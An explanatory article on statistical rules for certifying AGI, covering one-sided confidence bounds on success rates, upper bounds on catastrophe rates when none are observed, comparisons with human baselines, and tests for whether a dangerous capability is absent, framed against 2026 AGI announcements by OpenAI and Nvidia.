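# Statistical rules for certifying AGI: confidence bounds, resampling by task family, and catastrophe rates when none has been observed

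## What a statistical certificate of AGI would claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody has settled how to tell when a system qualifies. One approach is to treat this as a quality control problem, by testing the system on a large sample of tasks and using the results to estimate how often it would succeed, and how often it would do serious harm, on tasks of that sort in general. A statistical certificate of AGI would be a written finding of this kind that includes the permitted chance of error.

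The people who announced AGI in September 2026 offered no such certificate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a reporter's account of the briefing, in which Brockman granted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Huang had made such an announcement before, had recently dismissed the term as more or less meaningless, and used the same post to promote Nvidia's processors.

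The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) looked for the basis of both statements and reports that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman supposed that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after, a claim that no test result could contradict. ARC Prize, on whose puzzle benchmark Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model, declined to call it AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI also did not need a regulator's approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review before release is voluntary and expressly carries no power to clear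 a model, and that Europe has no check before release.

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft once included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 on. OpenAI's 2018 Charter publicly defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The contract reportedly defined it instead as systems able to generate the maximum profit due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold can be checked, but a narrow product could meet it by selling well enough.

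In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Confirmation by the panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and could have cut short Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not published a clear definition, criteria or the names of panel members. A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition and the process unchanged. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same summary of an amended agreement, under which the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The summary does not mention AGI or a panel. Willison inferred from the wording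 that the AGI clause had ended, and Brockman's remark at the September briefing that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger supports this inference.

The requirement that OpenAI submit any declaration of AGI to an outside panel ended along with the trigger. If such a panel had ever met, its members would have needed a rule for turning test results into a yes or a no.

### The two-part rule

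Call the system's true success rate $p$ and its true rate of catastrophic events $q$. A catastrophic event is a failure of a kind and severity that the evaluators defined in writing before the test. Nobody can observe $p$ or $q$ directly. What evaluators can compute from the results is a capability lower bound $L$, the success rate that the data show, at a stated confidence, to be exceeded, and a catastrophe upper bound $U$, the highest rate of catastrophic events still compatible with the data at a stated confidence. They choose a threshold for each in advance, $p_0$ for success and $q_0$ for catastrophe, and certify only if

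$$L > p_0 \quad \text{and} \quad U < q_0.$$

A single average would not be enough. If a system wrecks something irreplaceable in one run out of 500, its success rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody reading a capability score would notice. A system that refuses every task may harm no one, but it is useless. Given enough data, both systems fail the rule.

It also limits false certification, meaning the certification of a system whose true rate misses the threshold. Suppose each bound has 95% confidence. If the system is not capable enough ($p \le p_0$), it can pass only when the lower bound $L$ exceeds $p_0$ and therefore $p$, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the system is too dangerous ($q \ge q_0$), it can pass only when the upper bound $U$ is below $q_0$ and therefore $q$, which also happens at most 5% of the time. Since a pass requires both bounds to clear their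 thresholds, the chance of certifying an unfit system is at most 5% whichever requirement it misses. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The guarantee is weaker for the claim that both bounds are correct, because the two error probabilities can add up to 10%, which leaves at least 90% confidence in the pair.

A system that meets both requirements by a small margin can easily fail certification, because a short test leaves $L$ too low or $U$ too high. A refusal to certify may mean only that the evaluators ran too few tasks, so it does not show that the system is unfit.

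The rule combines published statistical methods developed for other purposes: confidence limits for a proportion, an upper limit on the rate of events that have not occurred, and resampling for grouped data. Using them together as a test for AGI is a proposal, not an agreed standard. AGI Society observes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

### From a score to a rate

A statistical certificate of AGI would make a claim about a rate in a population of tasks, nearly all of which the system has never been given. A test score describes only the tasks in the test, so it can differ from that rate. For example, a system that would succeed on 80% of the tasks in a population has about a one in eight chance of getting 85 or more right when it attempts 100 drawn at random. If it got exactly 85, its developer could truthfully report a score of 85%, but it would be false to claim that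 the system succeeds on at least 85% of the population.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their threshold is more explicit than anything Brockman or Huang offered. If only those ten tasks matter, the result is a count and needs no confidence bound. Statistical inference is needed when someone uses the eight successes as evidence about an eleventh task.

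The confidence level describes the method that produces the bound. If evaluators repeated the test many times, drawing new tasks and computing a new 95% lower bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds should lie at or below the true success rate. Saying that a particular bound has a 95% probability of being right about the system would also require an assumption about how likely various success rates were before the test.

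Coverage is how often a method's interval contains the true value over repeated evaluations. Ideally, it equals the stated confidence level, but it can fall well short if the formula relies on a false assumption about the data, most often that the runs are independent. A "95%" bound with 80% coverage would let through up to one in five unfit systems, instead of the stated maximum of one in twenty.

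Most published intervals are two-sided, and a 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A certifier needs only the lower bound, because nobody is misled if the system turns out to be better than that bound suggests. A one-sided bound therefore puts the whole permitted error, here 5%, at the lower end. This moves the lower bound slightly closer to the observed score, to where the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval would be. Using a one-sided bound is legitimate as long as the evaluators chose it beforehand, as part of preregistration (depositing the tasks, scoring, thresholds and analysis before anyone sees a result).

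The certificate also depends on what counts as one observation. Designers of tests with thousands of tasks usually write patterns and generate many tasks from each. A task family is a group of tasks that call on similar skills, such as preparing tax returns. A template is a pattern within the family, such as the return of a self-employed person with a home office and some foreign income. An instance is one task made from the template, with particular names and sums filled in, and a run is one attempt by the system at one instance. If the system misunderstands the rule on home offices, it will probably fail every instance of that template, so ten failures will provide little more information than one.

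The scope of the claim also depends on the level. Fresh instances of the same templates show whether the system can do the same tax return with new figures. An evaluator who claims that it can do tax returns has to treat the templates as a sample from all the templates that might have been written. An evaluator who claims that it is generally capable has to treat the tested families as representative of families that nobody tested. Certifying AGI requires this last claim, which rests on the fewest observations.

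### The definition fixes what is being estimated

The definition of AGI, not this arithmetic, determines which tasks belong in the population and what counts as success on them. Two recent definitions lead to quite different quantities to estimate.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities, worth 10% each, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of psychological testing. A score of 100% means AGI. The paper gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

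This definition is an awkward target for a certificate for two reasons. First, the lower confidence bound on a success rate stays below 100% after any finite number of runs, even flawless ones, so sampling could never establish that the system has reached 100%. That score makes sense only as a completed checklist. Second, the checklist specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues say they offer no dataset, and they invite evaluators to assess the tasks by hand and supplement them with the best tests available at the time. Two careful teams could therefore sample from different populations of tasks while both following the definition.

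*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also lists ten faculties, including perception, learning, metacognition and social cognition, but it scores a system by comparing it with people. It proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. A system with an 85% success rate would be at the median if half the adults did better, and at the 99th percentile if only one in a hundred did. Sampling the adults adds a second source of error to the estimate, since a different group would have set a different standard.

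Burnell and colleagues report the ten results separately, as a profile, so strength in one faculty cannot make up for weakness in another. They describe what it would mean for a system to beat the median, or the 99th percentile, on all ten, but they don't name either as the threshold for AGI. They also list three sources of uncertainty: the quality and variety of the tasks, whether a task isolates the faculty it is supposed to measure, and the randomness of the system's answers. More runs will reduce the uncertainty from randomness, and more varied tasks will help with the first source, but more data won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

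Neither scheme includes a catastrophe criterion, the second half of the rule, so a certifier who adopted either definition would have to write one from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components are all abilities, so a rare disaster would not affect the score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, matter for decisions about deployment, but they leave them outside the paper's scope.

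In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares Hendrycks and colleagues' definition with an earlier DeepMind scheme and with the ARC benchmarks, which reward efficiency in learning new skills. He concludes that the three measure different quantities rather than giving three estimates of the same one. He then tested a strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that only definitions based on task performance would certify it. The paper is a preprint, and he chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. He says that independent raters have yet to check the scores. His main point hardly depends on them, because a percentile among adults and a share of tasks completed are different quantities, and a confidence interval can't convert one into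 the other.

### The running example

The calculations use an imaginary system and a certifier who has chosen the simplest quantity, the share of tasks completed. The population is the system's operating distribution, which is the mix of tasks and conditions it encounters in use. The certifier assumes for now that the test represents that mix fairly.

| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Task families | 20 |
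| Templates in each family | 10 |
| Instances of each template | 10 |
| Runs of each instance | 1 |
| Total runs | 2,000 |
| Successes | 1,700 (85%) |
| Catastrophic events | 0 |
| Capability threshold, $p_0$ | 81% |
| Catastrophe threshold, $q_0$ | 1 in 1,000 runs (0.1%) |
| Confidence of each one-sided bound | 95% |

The certifier scores each run as a success or a failure and notes whether each failure was catastrophic. If the system files the tax return correctly but irrecoverably deletes the client's records, the run counts as a failure, and as a catastrophic one if the written definition covers such a loss. In the example, 300 runs failed, none catastrophically. The thresholds are illustrative. At the threshold of one catastrophe in 1,000 runs, a system that performed a million runs a day would cause a thousand catastrophes daily.

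The observed success rate is four points above its threshold, and the observed catastrophe rate is zero. Whether that is enough depends on how far the confidence bounds lie from the observed rates. For capability, the total of 1,700 successes in 2,000 runs doesn't show how they were spread across the 20 task families. The system might have succeeded on about 85 of the 100 runs in every family, or on every run in 17 families and none in the other three. These two results have the same total but are very different evidence about how the system would perform in a twenty-first family.

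## How a lower bound on capability is computed

If the system's successes are spread evenly over the 20 families and every run is an independent trial with the same chance of success, the evaluators have 2,000 observations. If all 100 runs in a family always succeed or fail together, they have only 20 observations, one for each family, and 17 of them are successes. The lower bounds for these two cases are about 18 percentage points apart. Both calculations treat the observations as independent. Most real tests fall between these cases and need the resampling methods described later.

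In this section, $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of successes and $\hat p = k/n$ is the observed rate. The permitted error is $\alpha = 0.05$.

### The exact bound

Suppose a system succeeds in 17 runs out of 20. Could its true success rate be only 60%? A system that good would get 17 or more right 1.6% of the time, so this would take remarkable luck. At a true rate of 65% the chance rises to 4.4%, and at 70% it is 10.7%, which is too likely to rule out. The chance is exactly 5% at a true rate of 65.6%, and that is the 95% lower bound. In general, the bound $L$ is the success rate at which a result this good or better would have probability $\alpha$:

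$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} L^i (1-L)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

Statisticians call this inverting a test. The test rejects a candidate rate if a system at or below that rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing at least this well. The lower bound $L$ is the point where the rejected rates end. Checking whether $L > p_0$ is therefore the same as testing the hypothesis that the true rate is at most $p_0$.

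*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced limits of this kind, with charts for finding them and for choosing a sample size. The method doesn't assume a large sample. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof for the lower limit. The bound can exceed the true rate only when the score is so high that a system with that true rate would reach it less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore too high less than 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is.

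The actual error is usually below 5%, because successes come in whole numbers. For a system with a true rate of 70%, 18 successes in 20 would push the bound above 70%, but 17 would not. The system scores 18 or more only 3.5% of the time, and a rule that also let 17 push the bound above 70% would have an error above 5%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) treats this as a trade-off. Some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level, but that guarantee makes the intervals wider.

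Nobody can rearrange the equation to give $L$ directly, except in special cases. Fortunately the binomial sum equals an integral of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, so

$$L = \text{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\; k,\; n-k+1),$$

the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of that distribution lies. Faust (1990), in *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions*, used this identity to compute some 400 pages of tables for the US Air Force, since few analysts at the time had a program for it and most fell back on approximations. It is now a single function call in most statistical software.

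*RubricWorld* (2026) points out that the beta distribution is only a way to compute the bound, not a prior distribution, which would be an assumption made before the test about how likely various success rates are. The paper applies exact limits in a rule much like the two-part certificate. The rule accepts an edit to an automated grader's instructions only if a lower bound on the rate of repaired errors is high enough and the upper bounds on newly introduced errors are low enough.

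The lower bound is zero when no runs succeed and $\alpha^{1/n}$ when all $n$ runs succeed. A perfect score on 20 runs therefore gives a lower bound of 86.1% on the success rate at 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$).

### Wald, Wilson and Hoeffding

The formula in most textbooks, known as the Wald bound, subtracts a multiple of the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

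$$L_{\text{Wald}} = \hat p - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.645.$$

The normal-approximation bound assumes that runs are independent and that there are enough of them for the observed success rate, $\hat p$, to follow a bell curve. It also estimates the standard error from $\hat p$, and that estimate is zero when every run succeeds ($1-\hat p = 0$) or every run fails ($\hat p = 0$). The interval then shrinks to a single point, at 100% or 0%. Twenty successes in 20 runs would therefore appear to prove that the system never fails, even though a system with a true success rate of 90% succeeds on all 20 runs about 12% of the time.

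This matters whenever testers run each task only a few times. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) raised the problem for AI agents that operate phones and computers, and recommended the Wilson interval instead of the Wald interval. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* warns that the Wald method's coverage can be badly off even in large samples when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

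Wilson's method, from 1927, starts from the same bell curve but gives each candidate rate $p$ its own standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It then looks for the rate that lies exactly $z$ of its own standard errors below the observed one. That means solving a quadratic equation, and the lower solution is

$$L_{\text{Wilson}} = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

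The extra terms keep the interval from shrinking to zero width when the observed score is 0% or 100%. Like the exact method, Wilson's method inverts a test, but its test is approximate, so the lower bound can come out slightly too high. With 17 successes in 20 attempts, the bound is 67.8%. A system with a true success rate of 67% would score 17 or more 6.4% of the time, so the bound would overstate its ability more often than the intended limit of 5%.

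Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without any bell curve:

$$L_{\text{Hoeffding}} = \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

This bound needs only independent scores between 0 and 1, so partial credit is allowed. The chance of success may differ from run to run, in which case the bound applies to the average chance. The margin it subtracts doesn't depend on the observed rate, because the formula allows for the most variable scores possible. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, use the upper version to bound the rate of unsafe outputs from AI agents, and acknowledge that it can be overly conservative when the scores vary little.

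| 95% lower bound | 1,700 in 2,000 | 17 in 20 | 20 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.6% | 65.6% | 86.1% |
| Wald | 83.7% | 71.9% | 100% |
| Wilson | 83.6% | 67.8% | 88.1% |
| Hoeffding | 82.3% | 57.6% | 72.6% |

If the 2,000 runs are independent, the choice of method hardly matters. All four bounds exceed the 81% threshold, so the example system meets the capability requirement. Only Hoeffding's bound is noticeably lower, and it would need about 8,100 runs at the same observed rate to match Wilson's bound at 2,000.

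With 17 successes in 20, none of the methods gives a lower bound near 81%, and their bounds differ by as much as 14 percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the natural choice for a certificate based on pass-or-fail runs, because it keeps the false certification rate at or below 5% at any sample size. Wilson's bound is a good approximation when a rate slightly above 5% is tolerable. Hoeffding's is useful when evaluators award partial credit, which Clopper–Pearson can't handle.

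### Why 1.645 and not 1.96

The multiplier $z$ comes from the bell curve. An observed rate lands more than 1.645 standard errors above the true rate 5% of the time, so a one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645. It lands more than 1.96 standard errors from the true rate in either direction 5% of the time, 2.5% on each side, so a two-sided 95% interval uses 1.96. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gets the one-sided version of Wilson's bound from the two-sided version by changing only $z$.

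The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a valid one-sided bound, but it has 97.5% confidence instead of 95% and is therefore lower. In Faust's tables, the exact lower limit for 17 successes in 20 drops from 65.6% to 62.1%, so a system that the one-sided 95% rule would certify against a threshold of 65% would fail. Offsetting this drop takes about 42% more runs, since the distance between the bound and the observed rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size and $(1.96/1.645)^2 \approx 1.42$.

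Papers on AI agents often use a two-sided interval where they need a one-sided bound. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a testing framework for agents, passes an agent only if the lower limit reaches the threshold, but it takes that limit from a two-sided interval. Its proof caps the chance that an unfit agent passes at 5%, when the true maximum is 2.5%. Zhang and Kang likewise use $\ln(2/\alpha)$ in their Hoeffding bound, although a one-sided bound needs only $\ln(1/\alpha)$. In the running example, using the two-sided form would lower the bound from 82.3% to 82.0%.

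These mistakes are conservative, but choosing which side to test after seeing the result raises the error rate. Suppose evaluators test whether a system's success rate is above the threshold when its score is high, and whether it is below the threshold when its score is low, allowing a 5% chance of error in each test. For a system exactly at the threshold, the chance of a wrong verdict is then close to 10%. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, dropped a special rule in 2007 after three years because it pushed coverage below 95% for some true rates. Its author advises choosing a one-sided or two-sided interval beforehand and keeping to that choice whatever the count.

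### When the threshold is human performance

So far the 81% threshold has been a fixed number. Suppose instead that the certifier wants to know whether the system does better than people, so it asks 100 people to attempt one task each from the same mix, and 81 succeed. The people's true success rate, $h$, is now unknown, like the system's. Another 100 people might have scored 77% or 85%.

The claim to establish is that $p - h$ is above zero. The two samples are separate, so their errors are independent and their variances add. With $m$ people and an observed human rate $\hat h$, the Wald-style lower bound on the difference is

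$$L_{p-h} = (\hat p - \hat h) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{m}}.$$

The standard error is 0.8 percentage points for the system's score and 3.9 for the people's. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.0 points, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 6.6. The observed advantage is 4 points, so the lower bound on the difference is −2.6 points, and people may well be better than the system. A certifier who treated the people's score of 81% as exact would have compared it with the system's lower bound of 83.6% and certified the system.

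More runs of the system wouldn't help, because even if its success rate were known perfectly, uncertainty in the human sample would subtract about 6.5 points from its 4-point advantage. The certifier needs a larger human sample, roughly 290 people if the observed rates stay the same. Each attempt should come from a different person, since five volunteers doing 20 tasks each would supply 100 attempts but only five independent people.

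Like other Wald formulas, this one is unreliable when rates are near 0% or 100%. A safer method computes an exact lower bound for the system's rate and an exact upper bound for people's, each with a permitted error of 2.5%. The chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%, so subtracting the people's upper bound from the system's lower bound gives a valid 95% lower bound on the difference. Here the two bounds are 83.4% for the system and 88.2% for people, so the lower bound on the difference is −4.8 points. Adding the two errors (a union bound) is cautious because it doesn't account for how unlikely both samples are to be far off at once.

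Giving the system and the people the same tasks can narrow the uncertainty. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) does this for two versions of an AI agent, and the algebra carries over. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which the two outcomes differ and $q$ the share of those tasks that the system wins. The difference in success rates is

$$p - h = (2q - 1)\,d.$$

If the outcomes differ on 20% of tasks and the system wins 60% of those, it is ahead by 4 points. The paper finds exact lower limits for $q$ and $d$. When the limit for $q$ is above one half, it puts both limits into the formula. Tasks that are easy or hard for everyone no longer add noise to the comparison.

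A certifier could also follow Burnell and colleagues and measure what percentage of adults the system outperforms. That percentage is a proportion estimated from a sample of adults, so the exact bound applies. If the system's own score is treated as exact, it would have to outperform at least 59 out of 100 adults to show that it beats the median adult on one faculty. It would have to outperform every adult in a sample of at least 299 to show that it is above the 99th percentile, so a panel of 50 experts is too small to show this even if the system outperforms them all.

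### Showing success and failing to show failure

The starting hypothesis is that the system's success rate is at or below the threshold, and the system is certified only if strong evidence rejects that hypothesis. If capability were presumed instead, and the certificate withheld only when the data disproved it, a weak test would make certification easier because it would be less likely to detect a shortfall.

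If a system gets 13 of 20 tasks right (65%), the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 82.3%, according to Faust's tables. That is above 81%, so the result doesn't establish that the system falls short, and the system would pass under the reversed rule. The developer's best strategy under that rule would be to run as few tasks as possible.

In a manufacturing example from NIST's handbook, inspectors find that 13% of 200 items are defective and want to know whether the true rate exceeds 10%. The one-sided lower bound is 9.6%, so they can't reject the hypothesis that at most 10% are defective. The sample is too small to show that the factory meets a 10% limit either, since the corresponding upper bound is 17.4%.

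The system exceeds the threshold if the lower bound is above it, and falls short if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, as it is for 17 successes in 20, where the exact bounds are 65.6% and 95.8%.

A small test can fail to show that a very good system meets the threshold. With 20 runs and a threshold of 81%, 19 successes give a lower bound of only 78.4%, so all 20 runs must succeed. A system with a true success rate of 95% would achieve this about 36% of the time. With 2,000 independent runs, about 1,650 successes (82.5%) are enough, and the same system would almost always reach that number.

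## What zero observed catastrophes can prove

The example system completed 2,000 runs without a catastrophic event, which is encouraging, but a fairly dangerous system could have done the same. If its true catastrophe rate $q$ were one in 2,000, it would complete that many runs without a catastrophe 37% of the time. At one in 1,000, the certifier's threshold, it would still do so 13.5% of the time.

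To turn this into a bound, start with a single run. The system avoids catastrophe in it with probability $1-q$. If the runs are independent, it avoids catastrophe in all $n$ of them with probability $(1-q)^n$, which shrinks as $q$ grows. The catastrophe upper bound $U$ is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 2,000 clean runs this gives 0.1497%, or about one in 670. That is above the 0.1% threshold, so the example system fails the catastrophe half of the rule even though no catastrophe was observed. It would have passed that half with another 995 clean runs.

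The formula is one minus the exact lower bound for a perfect score, $\alpha^{1/n}$.

### The rule of three

Taking logarithms turns the equation into $n\ln(1-U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. When $U$ is small, $\ln(1-U)$ is very close to $-U$, so

$$U \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Doctors know this as the rule of three, mainly through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety, says the rule's origin is unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

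The approximation is good enough for most purposes once $n$ passes 30, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that cost the patient a limb or their life, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The paper called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on a single study.

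For other confidence levels, replace 0.05 with the permitted error $\alpha$. The 3 then becomes $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 at 99% confidence. Solving for $n$ gives the length of the test:

| Catastrophe threshold | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

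Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs, while cutting the permitted catastrophe rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval overstates the number of runs needed, because it raises the numerator in the rule of three from 3 to 3.7. For a permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, this increases the requirement from 2,995 runs to about 3,690.

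The numbers in the table are valid only if runs are independent and the evaluators would have noticed a catastrophe. They would rise if runs of the same template resembled each other. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any "zero events" claim how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the scoring catches only 80% of catastrophes, 2,995 runs with none detected show that the rate of *detected* catastrophes is below 0.1%, so the true rate could be as high as 0.125%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,740 runs. Duration matters because some damage, such as a corrupted backup, may come to light only after scoring has ended.

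### Hours of operation, and tests with a few events

Some AI systems work continuously rather than in separate runs. An agent that manages a computer network might operate for weeks, so its catastrophe rate is naturally measured per hour. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the number in $T$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on $\lambda$ of $3.00/T$.

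To show at 95% confidence that such an agent causes fewer than one catastrophe a year, the evaluators therefore need three years of operation without a catastrophe, or about 26,300 hours. A hundred copies running in parallel would accumulate those hours in 11 days, if they fail independently. The constant rate is also a substantial assumption, because an agent that tends to go wrong in its hundredth hour of continuous work could pass any number of one-hour tests.

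Particle physicists have used the same arithmetic for decades in searches for unobserved processes. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), part of the field's standard reference work, gives the upper limit on the expected number of events after $k$ observed ones as half the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with $2(k+1)$ degrees of freedom. Dividing this limit by the hours, or by a large number of runs, gives the bound on the rate. The limit is 3.00 with no events, 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

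One catastrophe in the 2,000 example runs would have raised the upper bound from 0.15% to 0.24%, which is less than double. A single catastrophe therefore doesn't settle the question of certification on statistical grounds, though it may on other grounds.

The exact version for a count of runs is the upper Clopper–Pearson bound,

$$U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; n-k).$$

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use it to decide whether a buyer should accept a vendor's black-box control software. They reset the simulator and draw new random conditions before each trial to keep the trials independent. They accept the software only if the upper bound is no higher than the buyer's limit.

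The scheme counts a trial as a failure if the software either misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. This stops a vendor from passing off a useless controller as a safe one, but it would hide the rate of safety violations alone, which an AGI certifier most needs to know. The example system failed 300 of its 2,000 runs, so the upper bound on its combined failure rate would be 16.4%. More testing at the same success rate would not bring that bound close to 0.1%.

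### Why good systems fail the shortest test

The smallest test that can satisfy a threshold of one in 1,000 is 2,995 tasks without a catastrophe, but many acceptable systems would fail it. A system with a true catastrophe rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has a $0.9995^{2995}$, or 22%, chance of passing. It would fail certification the other 78% of the time.

A test's power is the chance that it passes a system that deserves to pass. For a zero-failure test, power depends on how far the system's catastrophe rate is below the threshold. A system ten times safer than required passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system has to be about 58 times safer than required.

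The remedy is a longer test that permits a few catastrophes. The evaluators choose the permitted number in advance, then run enough tasks to keep the upper bound below 0.1% even if that many occur. The table shows how many runs this requires and the benefit (run totals after the first row are rounded).

| Catastrophes permitted | Factor in place of 3 | Runs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
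|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

Every row has the same 5% limit on false certification, but the longer tests, which permit more catastrophes, are more likely to pass a system that is safe enough. If the system's catastrophe rate is a tenth of the threshold, permitting a single catastrophe provides most of that improvement. If its rate is half the threshold, the test needs about 19,400 runs, with up to 12 catastrophes permitted, to give it an 80% chance of passing.

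A system that caused ten catastrophes in testing can still receive a safety certificate, because ten events in 16,960 runs is a rate of only 0.06%, but this may be hard to explain to the public. A certifier might reasonably decide that some events are too grave to permit even once, although that rule would reject many systems that meet the threshold. The certifier has to make this choice before the test. An evaluator who plans for zero catastrophes, sees one and then extends the test to 4,740 runs has given the system a second chance to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly certifying it above 5%.

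The Particle Data Group describes a useful practice in physics, where experimenters report both the limit they obtained and the limit they would expect if the effect they are looking for doesn't exist. A certifier could likewise publish, before testing, the chance of passing at several true catastrophe rates. Readers would then know how much weight to give a failed certification.

### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

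Tests for dangerous capabilities raise the same problem. Here the rare event is a success, such as the system completing a cyberattack in a simulated network, and the developer wants to claim that the system can't do this.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. Given $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts, they test whether the true success rate is below a stated threshold. They derive exact tests and power curves, apply them to published evaluations, and report that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a model fails at a cyberattack in all fifty attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its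 success rate is still 5.8%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who could make a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose using the sequential probability ratio test, which they say saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is truly absent. After each trial, the evaluators compare how probable the results so far would be at two rates, one acceptable and one not, and stop once the results favour one rate strongly enough.

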